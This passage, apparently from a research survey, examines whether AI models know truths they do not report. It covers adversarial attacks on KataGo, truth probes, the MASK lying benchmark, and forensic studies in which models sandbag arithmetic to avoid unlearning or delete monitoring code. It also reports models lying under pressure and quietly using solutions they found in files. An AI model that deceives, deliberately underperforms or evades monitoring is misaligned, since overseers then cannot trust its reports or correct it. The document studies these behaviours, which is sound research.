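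Defenders of the argument accept that models will learn to talk about causation, but doubt that models will reliably apply this knowledge in their own decisions. They also warn that further training on new data may just replace old spurious correlations with new ones. The disagreement is partly about how well a model does when it faces a misleading pattern and can experiment.

### Letting models experiment

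In *CausalGame*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 30 language models a game of this kind. Each model designs a drone by deciding how well to protect each of seven parts. It can test designs on a total of 200 drones, in up to ten batches, and then submits a final design, which the researchers test on 1,000 drones.

In one group of scenarios, bad weather can destroy a drone's antenna, but a working antenna helps the enemy find the drone. The model gets damage data only for the drones that return, most of which have broken antennas. Protecting the antennas better would make things worse by helping the enemy find more drones, even though the damage makes it seem like the natural fix.

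On average, 68.0% of drones survived with the best model's designs, compared with 52.0% for randomly chosen designs and between 78% and 85% for the best possible designs. When the models saw a balanced sample instead of one dominated by survivors, average survival rose from 63.8% to 72.5%, so the misleading sample accounts for a good part of the shortfall. Claude Opus 4.5 tried a weakly protected antenna and saw 70% of the drones survive, but then submitted a design that protected the antenna more.

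The models also had to explain their designs. On each of the three criteria for causal reasoning, between 87% and 92% of sessions scored zero. The AI judges that scored the sessions agreed only moderately on these criteria, but the designs support the same conclusion.

Scores in the game correlated only weakly with scores on other benchmarks, below 0.35 for all but one, so models that are better in general were not reliably better at avoiding the trap. More reasoning did not reliably help either. GPT-5.5's survival rates were 66.8%, 67.8% and 65.4% at three increasing levels of reasoning effort. These differences are well within the normal variation between scenarios, so they don't show that reasoning did harm. Hägele and colleagues did find that errors were more scattered when models reasoned for longer, but that concerns how repeatable the errors are, not whether a false pattern caused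 them.

Some of the gap between the models and the best possible designs is due to sampling noise rather than confusion. If a model tests a design on 20 drones and the true survival rate is 75%, the observed rate is typically off by about 10 percentage points in either direction. Even a perfect reasoner would have trouble finding the best design with so few drones. Developers have also released stronger models since the test.

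Because of a mistake in the setup, some agents found the internal name of their scenario, which could include the word "trap". On those trials, drone survival was on average 18.5 percentage points higher than after the researchers hid the name. Perhaps the models understood misleading samples well enough once they had a reason to expect them. But drone survival reached 94% with one model, above the calculated optimum, so seeing the name may have helped in other ways.

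### The Go program that miscounts loops

The board game Go is a clearer case, because nobody doubts the program's ability. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it, called the group's liberties.

KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program searches possible continuations. The amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

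In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. This attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, although it loses to human amateurs. For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and this estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture.

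People can use the trick too. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. The researcher even won after giving KataGo a nine-stone head start, an advantage that a human professional would expect to be enough to beat anyone.

KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested a likely cause in the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*. Networks like KataGo's seem to judge a group by moving along it in every direction and adding up liberties until they reach the ends. A ring has no end, so they count the same liberties again. Suppose KataGo's ring has 5 liberties, the enemy group inside it has 7, and each player needs to capture the other's stones first. KataGo is losing the race, but if it counts the ring's liberties twice, it gets 10 and judges the ring safe.

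This is a spurious correlation in a superhuman player. Wu estimates that the simple count works in more than 99.9% of natural games, and even when the count is wrong, a large ring often survives. If the miscount decided one game in 10,000, correcting it would raise KataGo's win rate by at most 0.01 percentage points, and training would gain more from improving almost anything else. Self-play makes this worse because the opponent is a copy that makes the same miscount, so neither side has a reason to attack a ring that both evaluate as safe. KataGo could therefore keep getting stronger in ordinary games without exposing the mistake.

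KataGo's error also looks like confusion rather than unreported knowledge, because KataGo uses its estimate to choose its own moves and loses games when the estimate is wrong. When Wang and colleagues broke a ring by changing one stone, a few parts of the network responded strongly, so something in KataGo registers the difference. But those parts could be computing the faulty count itself, and the researchers found nothing that tracks whether the ring is about to be captured.

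### Attempts to repair it

More search helps, but at a high cost. The attacker's win rate fell to 82% when KataGo used a million visits per move and to 72% at 10 million, which would take more than an hour per move even on a powerful home computer. (Each of these two figures comes from only 50 games.)

The next idea was to supply exceptions. From December 2022, Wu started a small fraction of KataGo's training games from positions that already contained rings. KataGo learned to beat the original attacker, but in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new attackers that beat it with slightly different rings. They also tried nine rounds of training in which attacker and defender took turns to improve, and a Go program built on a transformer, a different type of network. The last two figures for KataGo's December 2023 version and the other programs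 show how far this got:

| Go program | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, before training on rings | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on rings | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on rings | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained further on rings | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

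The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the project. The rows don't rank the defences fairly, because the programs faced different attackers. Each defence made attacks harder, and another attacker won 81% of games against the nine-round defender at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Still, no defence held against every new attacker, and finding a new attack usually took much less computation than training the defence.

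The transformer result tests Wu's suspicion that the type of network was partly the cause. KataGo's original network passes information between neighbouring points, which makes loops hard to track. A transformer can connect distant points directly, yet it made the same mistake. Tseng and colleagues conclude that self-play is a likely cause, though they can't rule out a weakness of deep learning in general. *ResTNet* (2024) describes a network that combines the two types and significantly reduces the attack's average success rate from 70.44%. Tseng and colleagues consider this network more robust but still vulnerable.

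The attackers also found an unrelated "gift attack", in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones because it doesn't account for the rules stopping it from recapturing. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits. Fixing one known confusion therefore doesn't rule out others.

It is less clear how far this applies to language models. KataGo learned only from its own games, and nobody can explain the problem to it. A human novice can learn to defend against the ring from a short explanation, and a language model might too. Training can also help without a complete list of weaknesses. In *GPT-Red* (2026), language models became steadily better at resisting malicious instructions as they trained against an attacker that was also improving. But robustness should be easier to achieve in Go than in most domains, since the rules are fixed, an attacker can only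 make legal moves, and the program is far better than any human. Tseng and colleagues expect the problem to be harder in more open settings.

### The rate of confused failures and their share

All this evidence concerns how often models fail through confusion. It doesn't settle what share of their failures are due to confusion, because that also depends on how often they fail in other ways. Here is an invented example in which the rate falls but the share rises:

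| Failures in 10,000 tasks | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Through confusion | 400 | 90 |
| With unreported knowledge | 100 | 10 |
| Total | 500 | 100 |
| Share through confusion | 80% | 90% |

The newer model fails through confusion on 0.9% of tasks, compared with 4% for the older model, but confusion accounts for a larger share of its failures because failures with unreported knowledge have fallen by a larger factor. This could happen if developers found a good way to train models to be honest. If the number of failures with unreported knowledge had stayed the same, the share due to confusion would have fallen, even with the same improvement in the model's understanding of the world. The total number of confused failures may also rise if people use the newer model more. On 100,000 tasks, it would fail through confusion 900 times, compared with 400 times for the older model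 on 10,000 tasks.

The rate also depends on who chooses the tasks. Suppose a Go program loses one ordinary game in 10,000 because of a ring, but loses 97% of games against opponents who know how to exploit this weakness. If 1% of its opponents know how, the program will lose nearly 1% of its games this way, about 98 times the ordinary rate. A test against ordinary opponents would miss almost all of these losses.

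## Do models hold truths they do not state, and does the gap grow?

The argument that unreported knowledge is the main danger depends on a gap between what models know and what they say, and on that gap lasting or widening as models become more capable. Researchers have looked for such gaps by reading models' activations and by asking a model the same question in different circumstances, and they have found several. In some cases the model can't retrieve a fact it has stored, which is hardly concealment. In others it contradicts the answer it gives when nobody is pressing it to say otherwise.

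### How a probe works

Suppose researchers want to know whether a language model registers that a statement is true. They collect 2,000 statements, half of them false, and run each one through the model. At one stage of the calculation (a layer), they record the activations, typically several thousand numbers, as a list $h$. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

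$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $w$ is the list of weights, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ is a function that converts any number into one between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives 50%, and a total of 2 gives about 88%. The researchers adjust $w$ and $b$ until the probe gives high probabilities to the true statements and low ones to the false ones. They don't change the language model.

They then test the probe on new statements. Good results on the training statements alone would mean very little, because a probe with more weights than training examples can usually fit any labels, even random ones. If the probe does well on new statements, the activations contain information that a weighted sum can use to separate true statements from false ones in this collection.

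Levinstein and Herrmann warned that what a probe detects may not be truth, and that the model may never use it. If the probe finds nothing, the information could still be in another layer, or in a form too complicated for a weighted sum to detect.

A probe like this also needs labels, so people must already know the answers. This is a problem if the aim is to learn what a model knows that people don't.

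### Searching for truth without labels

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to train a probe without labels. Its method, contrast-consistent search, uses the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

The researchers take a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and write it out twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". They run both versions through the model and record the activations. One group of texts always ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", so they subtract each group's average activation to remove most of that difference. Then they train a probe to give a probability $p^+$ that the "Yes" version is true and a probability $p^-$ that the "No" version is. Nobody tells the probe which is right. Training minimises the sum of two terms instead:

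$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2$$

$$L_{\text{confidence}} = \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by answering 50% every time, so the confidence term penalises it unless at least one probability is close to 0. Only a probe that is both consistent and confident gets a low total:

| $p^+$ | $p^-$ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Total |
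|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

Swapping the probabilities in the top row leaves the total unchanged, so the method sorts the questions into two groups without determining which group has the answer "yes". For their evaluation, Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy.

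"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested six models on ten sets of questions. One model had already trained on most of that data, so the averages here cover the other five. A probe trained without labels on the models' internal activations was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one option. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%.

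In the test that came closest to measuring unreported knowledge, the prompt began with a series of wrongly answered questions, to encourage the model to answer wrongly too. Most of the models weren't much affected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. In this model, at least, the bad examples made the answers worse without removing the information about which answers were right.

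*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that any yes-or-no property of a question can be as consistent as truth. Burns and colleagues had expected few other features of a model to be. For example, a probe could answer $p^+ = 1$ and $p^- = 0$ for questions that contain an even number of letters, and the reverse for the rest. The probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the loss are 0 and the probe gets a perfect score regardless of which answers are true.

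The theorem shows that such probes exist, though training might not find them. The researchers therefore ran experiments, mainly with Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights. They gave it film reviews to classify as positive or negative, adding "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Contrast-consistent search did well without the extra words. With them, its accuracy fell to chance (50%), and many of the probes distinguished "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. Two simpler methods, which look for the largest division in the activations, failed in the same way.

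Real data won't contain stray words like "banana", but it may well contain opinions. When the researchers inserted a sentence saying that someone called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, again chosen at random, the methods learned to predict Alice's opinion. When the prompt instead described Alice's views only in general terms, almost half of the contrast-consistent probes learned her opinion on the affected examples. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting point.

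Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods to have the same trouble telling a model's knowledge from that of a character it is simulating. This is the problem of the direct translator and the human simulator again, in a method meant to avoid it. But their experiments don't count against the idea that models hold unstated knowledge, because the activations still separated positive from negative reviews, though less prominently than they separated Alice's opinions.

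### Models trained to give wrong answers

One way to test these methods is to build a model that is known to give wrong answers to questions it can answer correctly. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) describes models trained to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a particular mistake when "Bob" appeared. In one set of questions, the model had to judge whether sums were correct. Bob's rule was to add one to the first digit of the true total, so with "Bob" in the prompt the model should reject $24 + 51 = 75$ and accept $24 + 51 = 85$. The researchers trained 96 of these "quirky" models, using twelve sets of questions and eight base models with between 410 million and 12 billion weights.

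They then trained probes only on prompts with Alice's name and applied them to prompts with Bob's. On Alice's prompts, the true answer and the model's answer were always the same, so a probe could have learned to predict either one. A probe that had learned to predict the model's answer would have repeated the model's mistakes on Bob's prompts.

Probes on the middle layers mostly kept tracking the truth, while those on later layers sometimes followed the output. To measure this, the researchers used a score that gives the chance that a probe ranks a random true example above a random false one, so that 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the hardest test, they trained the probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's difficult ones. The best method scored 0.79. A probe trained on Bob's wrong labels scored 0.53 and one trained on correct labels for Alice scored 0.87, so the method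 recovered about three quarters of the difference:

$$\frac{0.79 - 0.53}{0.87 - 0.53} \approx 0.76$$

(The published figure, from unrounded scores, is 75%.) When the test questions were no harder than the training ones, the best method recovered 89%.

Contrast-consistent search recovered 54% when the researchers applied it only to Alice's easy questions, but 15% when they applied it to all the questions, including those assumed to have no labels. The method's main appeal was that it could learn from unlabeled questions, but including them made it perform worse.

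These results are encouraging for efforts to read what a model knows, but they show little about how often models know a truth they don't state. The researchers created the gap themselves. They also kept rewarding correct answers under Alice's name, which encouraged each model to keep working out the truth. A model trained only on Bob's arithmetic might have stopped calculating the real sum. Each model had learned to give one set of answers under Alice's name and another under Bob's, which isn't withholding in the ordinary sense.

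Fabien Roger, Ryan Greenblatt and others had already built benchmarks for detecting measurement tampering, which are closer to the story of the vault. As Mallen and colleagues describe them, these benchmarks train models to predict measurements that stand in for an outcome, as the camera picture does for the diamond. The researchers then train a detector only on cases where the measurements are accurate, and test whether it still predicts the real outcome when they aren't. The gap comes from training the model on the measurements instead of the outcome, and nobody tells it to give false answers. But unlike the training under Alice's name, this training doesn't teach the model the truth, so when a detector fails, the model may have known about the tampering or only about the measurements.

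Cooney's reasoning models were trained to have hidden beliefs, so they come closer to concealing something. Lie detectors performed poorly on them, which suggests that the success with Bob may not carry over to a model that has learned to conceal what it believes.

### Harder conditions for the same methods

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these methods still work in conditions closer to real use. Elicitation means getting a model's best answer out of it. The paper compared methods that use no labels with methods that learn from easy labelled questions and are meant to carry over to hard ones. The easy questions asked which of two numbers is larger. The experiments used the 8- and 70-billion-weight versions of Llama 3.1, before any training as an assistant.

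They first tested misleading features that stand out more than the truth does. They used correct and incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems, and added a misleading feature to some of them at random. When the feature was a character who agreed with the solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation lowered it by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than 2. The researchers suggest that a character's agreement is simply more prominent to the model than punctuation.

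For a collection of political statements, the prompt determined whether the desired answer was a statement's political leaning or its truth. Every method sorted the statements by leaning when the prompt asked for that, but when it asked whether a statement was true, all but one type of method still sorted them more by leaning than by truth.

The second difficulty was unbalanced data. Someone searching for sabotage in a computer's command history will have thousands of harmless examples and perhaps no harmful ones. This could be a particular problem for contrast-consistent search, because if every claim in the training set is correct, the "Yes" version is always true and the "No" version is always false. Subtracting each version's average then removes the difference between true and false along with the difference between "Yes" and "No".

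On mathematics, the method did get worse when all the training solutions were correct. When all of them were wrong, it did about as well as usual, or better, although by the same reasoning it should have got worse there too. The results were clearer for computer commands. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, almost every method scored 0.75 or lower at ranking safe commands above malicious ones. The exception was the probe trained on comparing numbers, which was not trained on the unbalanced data. It scored 0.87 on the larger model, but only 0.67 on the smaller one.

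Finally, the researchers mixed the mathematics with political claims about what ought to happen, which have no correct answer for a model to reveal. A good method would give the political claims middling scores and keep extreme scores for the mathematics. The researchers measured how much of the total spread in scores came from the mathematics. A share of 50% would mean that a method was as confident about politics as about mathematics. No method reached 60%, although some did well on the mathematics. Someone reading the output would see a confident verdict on an unanswerable question and could not tell that it was worthless.

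Two possible fixes, combining many probes and combining labelled with unlabelled training, helped only in some cases. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes a third, which sorts the activations into clusters and subtracts each cluster's average separately. This should remove the effect of something like Alice's opinion. Canavan and colleagues also tried this method on a smaller scale and didn't think it changed their conclusions.

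Some of the data was artificial, especially the mixture of sums and politics, and the experiments left out several kinds of training and didn't test a model that deliberately interferes with the method. The results are worrying because people need these methods most where they have no answers to check them against, so a probe that had learned political leaning instead of truth might go unnoticed until it did damage.

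### Facts that a model cannot bring out

Nobody trained a gap into the models in the next two studies. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked three ordinary language models, with 7 to 9 billion weights, about 1,700 questions on obscure facts, such as who wrote a book or which company makes a vehicle. For each question they collected 1,000 sampled answers and added the correct answer if it was missing. They then tested how well various scores ranked the right answers above the wrong ones:

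$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of a right and a wrong answer}}$$

Gekhman and colleagues gave a model's answers several scores based only on what a user could observe, such as the probability that the model would produce an answer, or that it would say "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. They also scored the answers with a probe on the model's activations. If the probe ranked the answers better than any observable score did, they counted the difference as hidden knowledge.

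One of the questions was which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The candidates included two right answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Ranking the answers by how likely the model was to say them put only three pairs in the right order, with "BMW" ranked first. Asking the model whether each answer was true ordered five pairs correctly. The probe ordered all eight correctly, although the model had never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts.

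Across the three models, the probe's average relative advantage over the best observable score was 40%, equivalent to ranking 70% of pairs correctly instead of 50%. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, but the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. The share falls to 7.2% after excluding questions where the model gave the correct answer a probability of 1% or more.

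Gekhman and colleagues describe the model in such cases as knowing the answer perfectly, but they mean only that the probe ranks the right answer above the wrong ones. For the Volvo question, the probe gave "Volvo Buses" a probability of 46.5% and "Volvo" 8%. A person who thought an answer slightly more likely to be wrong than right, but better than the alternatives, wouldn't usually claim to know it perfectly. As in Liu and colleagues' experiment, some of the probe's advantage may also come from its training on labelled examples of the same four kinds of question.

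The gap varied widely between models. It was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama, which was fairly good at judging whether a proposed answer was true. Llama could therefore confirm many correct answers that it couldn't produce. This looks much more like failed retrieval than withholding, and the model had no incentive to hide a fact such as the maker of a bus.

Xia, Zhang and colleagues ran the clearest test of failed retrieval in *Knowing Without Naming* (November 2026). They gave six models definitions of 1,503 English and 903 Chinese words, and asked for the word. They counted a failure only if the model missed the word in all 21 attempts. The models failed on 15–29% of the English words and 57–72% of the Chinese ones, which were harder. Yet they usually picked the missing word out of four options. Excluding unclear cases, the failures in which the model recognised the word outnumbered the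 others by 11.2 to 1 in English and 4.9 to 1 in Chinese.

A model can pass a multiple-choice test by working out which option fits, so the researchers also tried giving it the word's first letter. Qwen2.5-72B had answered "isolationism" 21 times when given a definition of "unilateralism". When told that the word began with "u", it answered correctly in all 20 attempts, compared with none of 20 new attempts without the letter. Across all the English failures, models produced the right word in 11.2% of new attempts without a hint, 61.6% with the correct first letter, and 4.8% with a wrong letter. In Chinese, where the hint was the first character, the rate rose from 4.5% to 34.3%.

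The letter helped just as much on the 330 of 640 English failures that human annotators confirmed had a single right answer. This suggests it did more than help the model choose between several words that fitted the definition. The model had the word but couldn't produce it from the definition alone, whether it then retrieved the stored word or searched its vocabulary for one that fitted both the definition and the letter. The researchers still can't say which of these it does.

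Asking the model didn't reveal this. When it had the option of answering that a word was on the tip of its tongue, it did so about as often for words it couldn't recognise as for words it could. Its stated confidence that it would recognise a word predicted whether it could name the word no better than chance. Measurements such as how widely its sampled answers varied did better, but they didn't reliably separate the two kinds of failure either. These models seem to lack a good way of telling that they know something, rather than to be keeping quiet about it.

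Retrieval failures make a positive probe result harder to interpret. If a model's activations favour the truth but its answer is wrong, the model may need only a hint to answer correctly. Asking the models to think step by step also helped with the English failures, giving a success rate 31.1 percentage points higher than simply asking again.

### Contradicting an answer it has already given

The MASK benchmark comes closer to testing for withholding, because a model that lies in it has already shown that it can produce the answer it contradicts. The prompts gave the models an incentive to lie, but nobody trained them to lie for the test. Ren and colleagues found that Grok 2 contradicted its own belief in 63.0% of examples, GPT-4o in 44.5%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%, the lowest rate among the ten leading models in one comparison. The models also admitted to lying when questioned afterwards.

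In many of these lies, the model is following instructions. For example, a user asks for a misleading press statement and the model writes one. Such lies often mislead a future reader rather than the user, who may already know the truth. This is still a failure of honesty and can do harm, but it differs from a system hiding a theft from its owner.

Fairly simple interventions can also narrow the gap. One is "steering", which adds a fixed pattern to a model's activations while it writes to make honest answers more likely. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that three steering methods raised the MASK honesty score of Llama-3.3-70B from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%. The improvement was largest for known facts and smaller for unfamiliar tasks such as requests involving statistics. Steering doesn't teach the model any facts,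 so the model must already have been able to give many more honest answers.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model sometimes wrote, when instructed to, that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids. In its written reasoning, it recognised that the claim was false but went along with the request, partly because it judged that the lie would do little harm. The unreported knowledge can therefore be found in the reasoning without a probe.

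Anthropic also looked for truths that the model left out of both its reasoning and its answer. It used a tool that describes activations in ordinary language, mostly on transcripts from an early version of the model. In some, the model seemed to register that a caveat mattered but didn't mention it. In others, it made something up and its activations appeared to mark this as a fabrication. The company did not consider these findings signs of serious misalignment. The findings came from conversations that its monitoring had already flagged, so they show that such cases occur but not how common they are.

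### Whether capability widens the gap

MASK offers the most direct evidence of a trend. Ren and colleagues compared 27 models and found that those with more computation tended to be more accurate but also to lie more. Computation had a rank correlation of 87.3% with accuracy and −59.9% with honesty, on a scale where 100% means two rankings match exactly and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

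Part of this could be an artefact of the scoring. The honesty score is the share of examples in which the model doesn't lie, and a model can't be counted as lying when it has no consistent belief. Suppose a weak model has a belief in 50% of cases and lies in half of those. It lies in 25% of all cases and scores 75%. If a stronger model has a belief in 90% of cases and lies in 40% of those, it lies in 36% of all cases and scores 64%, so it looks less honest even though it contradicts a smaller share of its beliefs.

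An appendix to the MASK paper includes a score that leaves out cases where the model has no belief. The researchers report that variations on their score gave slightly weaker but still negative correlations between honesty and scale, and they are confident only that honesty doesn't improve with scale. They think how developers design and train a model probably explains most of the differences in honesty between models.

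Later tests support the cautious reading. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises experiments that follow the MASK procedure, in which about 83% of models yielded to pressure. Larger and generally more capable models weren't reliably more honest, and neither were better reasoners. Models of similar size and accuracy differed widely in honesty depending on who made them.

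Scores for Anthropic's models in 2026 are consistent with this. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a MASK honesty rate of 95.4% for that model, 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. All three are far above the 73.4% implied by the lie rate of Claude 3.7 Sonnet a year earlier, even allowing for differences in the test. In September, however, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less honest on MASK than the Claude models released since Mythos Preview, although it was among the company's most capable. A rise and then a fall within a year would be hard to explain if capability controlled the score. Training can evidently close much of the gap between what models know and what they report, and a later round of training can widen it again.

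Anthropic also tests for omissions, which MASK leaves out. In some of its coding tasks, the files already contain the solution. Claude Mythos 5.1 used such a solution without telling the user 70.1% of the time. Three other recent Claude models did this less often, though the differences could be due to chance, and three more, including the older Mythos Preview, did it more often, so there is no obvious trend. Although the new model was less honest under pressure than its predecessors, it was also less likely to claim falsely that it had finished a task in Anthropic's broader simulated conversations.

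Models may behave more honestly when they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, November 2026) collects Anthropic's figures for how often a model's activations linked the thought of being tested to a choice it made. This happened in 32% of test conversations for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. The rise does not measure withheld truths, since a model may think it is in a test and say so. As cheema complains, the figures also don't show whether the thought made the models behave better or worse. But if it makes them more honest, scores from tests like MASK will understate the gap between what models believe and what they say in ordinary use.

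For retrieval failures there is a trend, and it goes the other way. Xia and colleagues gave the same English words to models of different sizes:

| Model | Words it never named | Recognised but never named | Recognised for each one not recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.4% | 26.3% | 13.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.7% | 22.0% | 12.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 23.3% | 21.4% | 16.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 18.7% | 16.8% | 14.1 |
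| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.3% | 19.4% | 7.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14.5% | 12.4% | 7.8 |

Larger models had fewer words that they knew but couldn't produce. The ratio in the last column shows no steady trend, so the number of failures fell without a consistent change in their make-up. However, the list of words was fixed, and a larger model also learns rarer words that weren't on it, so the gap could shrink on any given list and still grow in total. For example, if a small model knows 1,000 obscure words and can't produce 30% of them, it fails on 300, while a larger model that knows 10,000 and can't produce 10% fails on 1,000.

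Nobody has measured whether the gap grows with model size for obscure facts, because Gekhman and colleagues tested only models of similar size. The gap differed greatly between Gemma and Llama, which suggests that how a model is built and trained matters at least as much as modest differences in scale.

There is also no measured trend for the gap that worries Christiano and colleagues most, the one on questions people can't check, because measuring it would require knowing the answers. Researchers can imitate this with difficult questions whose answers they keep out of the probe's training, as Mallen and colleagues did with Bob. In that experiment, the probes recovered more of the truth from more capable base models, which suggests that knowledge becomes easier to read as models improve, at least up to 12 billion weights. The experiment can't show whether the gap grows naturally as models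 improve, because the researchers created the gap themselves.

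## When a model misbehaves, did it know what it was doing?

Most of the gaps researchers have found between what models know and what they say involve quiz questions and artificial tasks. Whether a model knew what it was doing matters more when it cheats on a test or breaks into somebody's computer. In those cases, investigators have a specific action to explain and usually the model's written reasoning to examine. They can also rerun the same model in the same situation hundreds of times, changing one detail each time.

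Asking whether a model knew what it was doing can mean asking whether it understood what its action would do, or whether it knew that its overseers would object. A model that deletes an alarm program while clearing out old files may not know what the program does, or it may know and think the owner wants it gone. Investigators mostly ask about the overseers' objection, because DeepMind's distinction between misalignment and mistakes depends on whether the model knew of it.

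### How an investigation works

*Model Incrimination*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, presents a method for investigating worrying model behavior and applies it to six situations. The method is also called model forensics, which is a better name because an investigation may clear the model.

Investigators start by reading the model's chain of thought in many runs. Written reasoning can leave out what drove an action, so they treat it as a source of rival hypotheses about how the model understood its situation. They work out what each hypothesis predicts if some feature of the situation changes, then make that change and run the model again.

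Take the earlier example of a model that deletes its own monitoring code, either to speed up a slow program or to escape monitoring. An investigator could try three changes:

| Change to the situation | If the model wanted a faster program | If the model wanted to escape monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| The monitoring code no longer slows anything down | It deletes the code less often | It deletes the code as often as before |
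| Some unrelated code is very slow | It deletes that code too | It leaves that code alone |
| A second monitor appears that takes no time to run | It leaves the monitor alone | It tries to remove the monitor |

Nobody can check a model's true motive afterwards, and a single experiment can easily mislead, so the researchers want several experiments with different weaknesses to support the same conclusion. Aditya and Gerson asked Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to improve an email to investors. The company's files included a legal review showing that its main client used the product for mass surveillance. In 65% of runs, the model raised this with the investors. When the researchers removed the ethically troubling content, the rate fell to 35%, and it came close to zero only when they removed several other concerns as well. Changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden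 made a difference only after the stronger concerns were gone, so testing the country alone would have led to the wrong conclusion that it didn't matter.

The model's own account was also a poor guide to why it acted. It gave many reasons at once, and the ethical reason had the largest effect, but the model gave another reason more often. It disclosed the problem in 88% of runs when writing to the company's board but in only 23% when writing to a regulator, a difference that is hard to explain by ethics alone.

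### A low score on purpose

In a companion study, Gerson and Aditya gave models arithmetic questions and a documentation file. According to the file, a model that scored above 50% would undergo "unlearning", training that removes abilities, instead of being deployed. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model that can answer nearly all such questions correctly, scored 50% or less in 60.5% of runs. R1 appeared to be hiding its ability so that it would be deployed.

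R1's reasoning suggested instead that it may have been trying to do what the user wanted. It often quoted a sentence about wanting to determine whether it could be deployed, and combined this with the rule about high scores. If the user wants a model that can be deployed, and only low scorers can be, the user seems to be asking for a low score.

To test this, the researchers removed the sentence about deployment and made the file longer, so that it read less like an order. They also moved the rule into a list of past changes at the bottom, with a note that it still applied. They didn't tell R1 to do its best, because that would have added a new instruction as well as clarifying the old one. R1's rate of low scores fell to 4.2%, roughly what ordinary errors would produce. In another version, they left the rule where it was but put a comment above it saying that it was for developers and that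 models should ignore it. R1's rate in that version was 6.5%. The rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 31.6% to 0%.

R1 could do the arithmetic throughout. If Gerson and Aditya are right, it was confused about what the user wanted, and gave wrong answers because it took that to be the task.

But putting the rule at the end of a longer file also makes it easier to overlook, and a comment telling models to ignore it is close to an instruction. So a model that did care about deployment might still score higher after these changes because it overlooked or ignored the threat.

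### The dispute over o3

The write-up concluded that unclear instructions fully explained both models' low scores. In the online discussion of it, a critic who knew the o3 case in detail disagreed, arguing that almost any misbehaviour will disappear under some combination of changes, and that an investigator can then say the model was confused. The critic also pointed to other experiments on o3, including some that varied the consequences of a high score without the confusing words about deployment. These experiments suggested that o3 did care about being deployed, which the new study would have missed.

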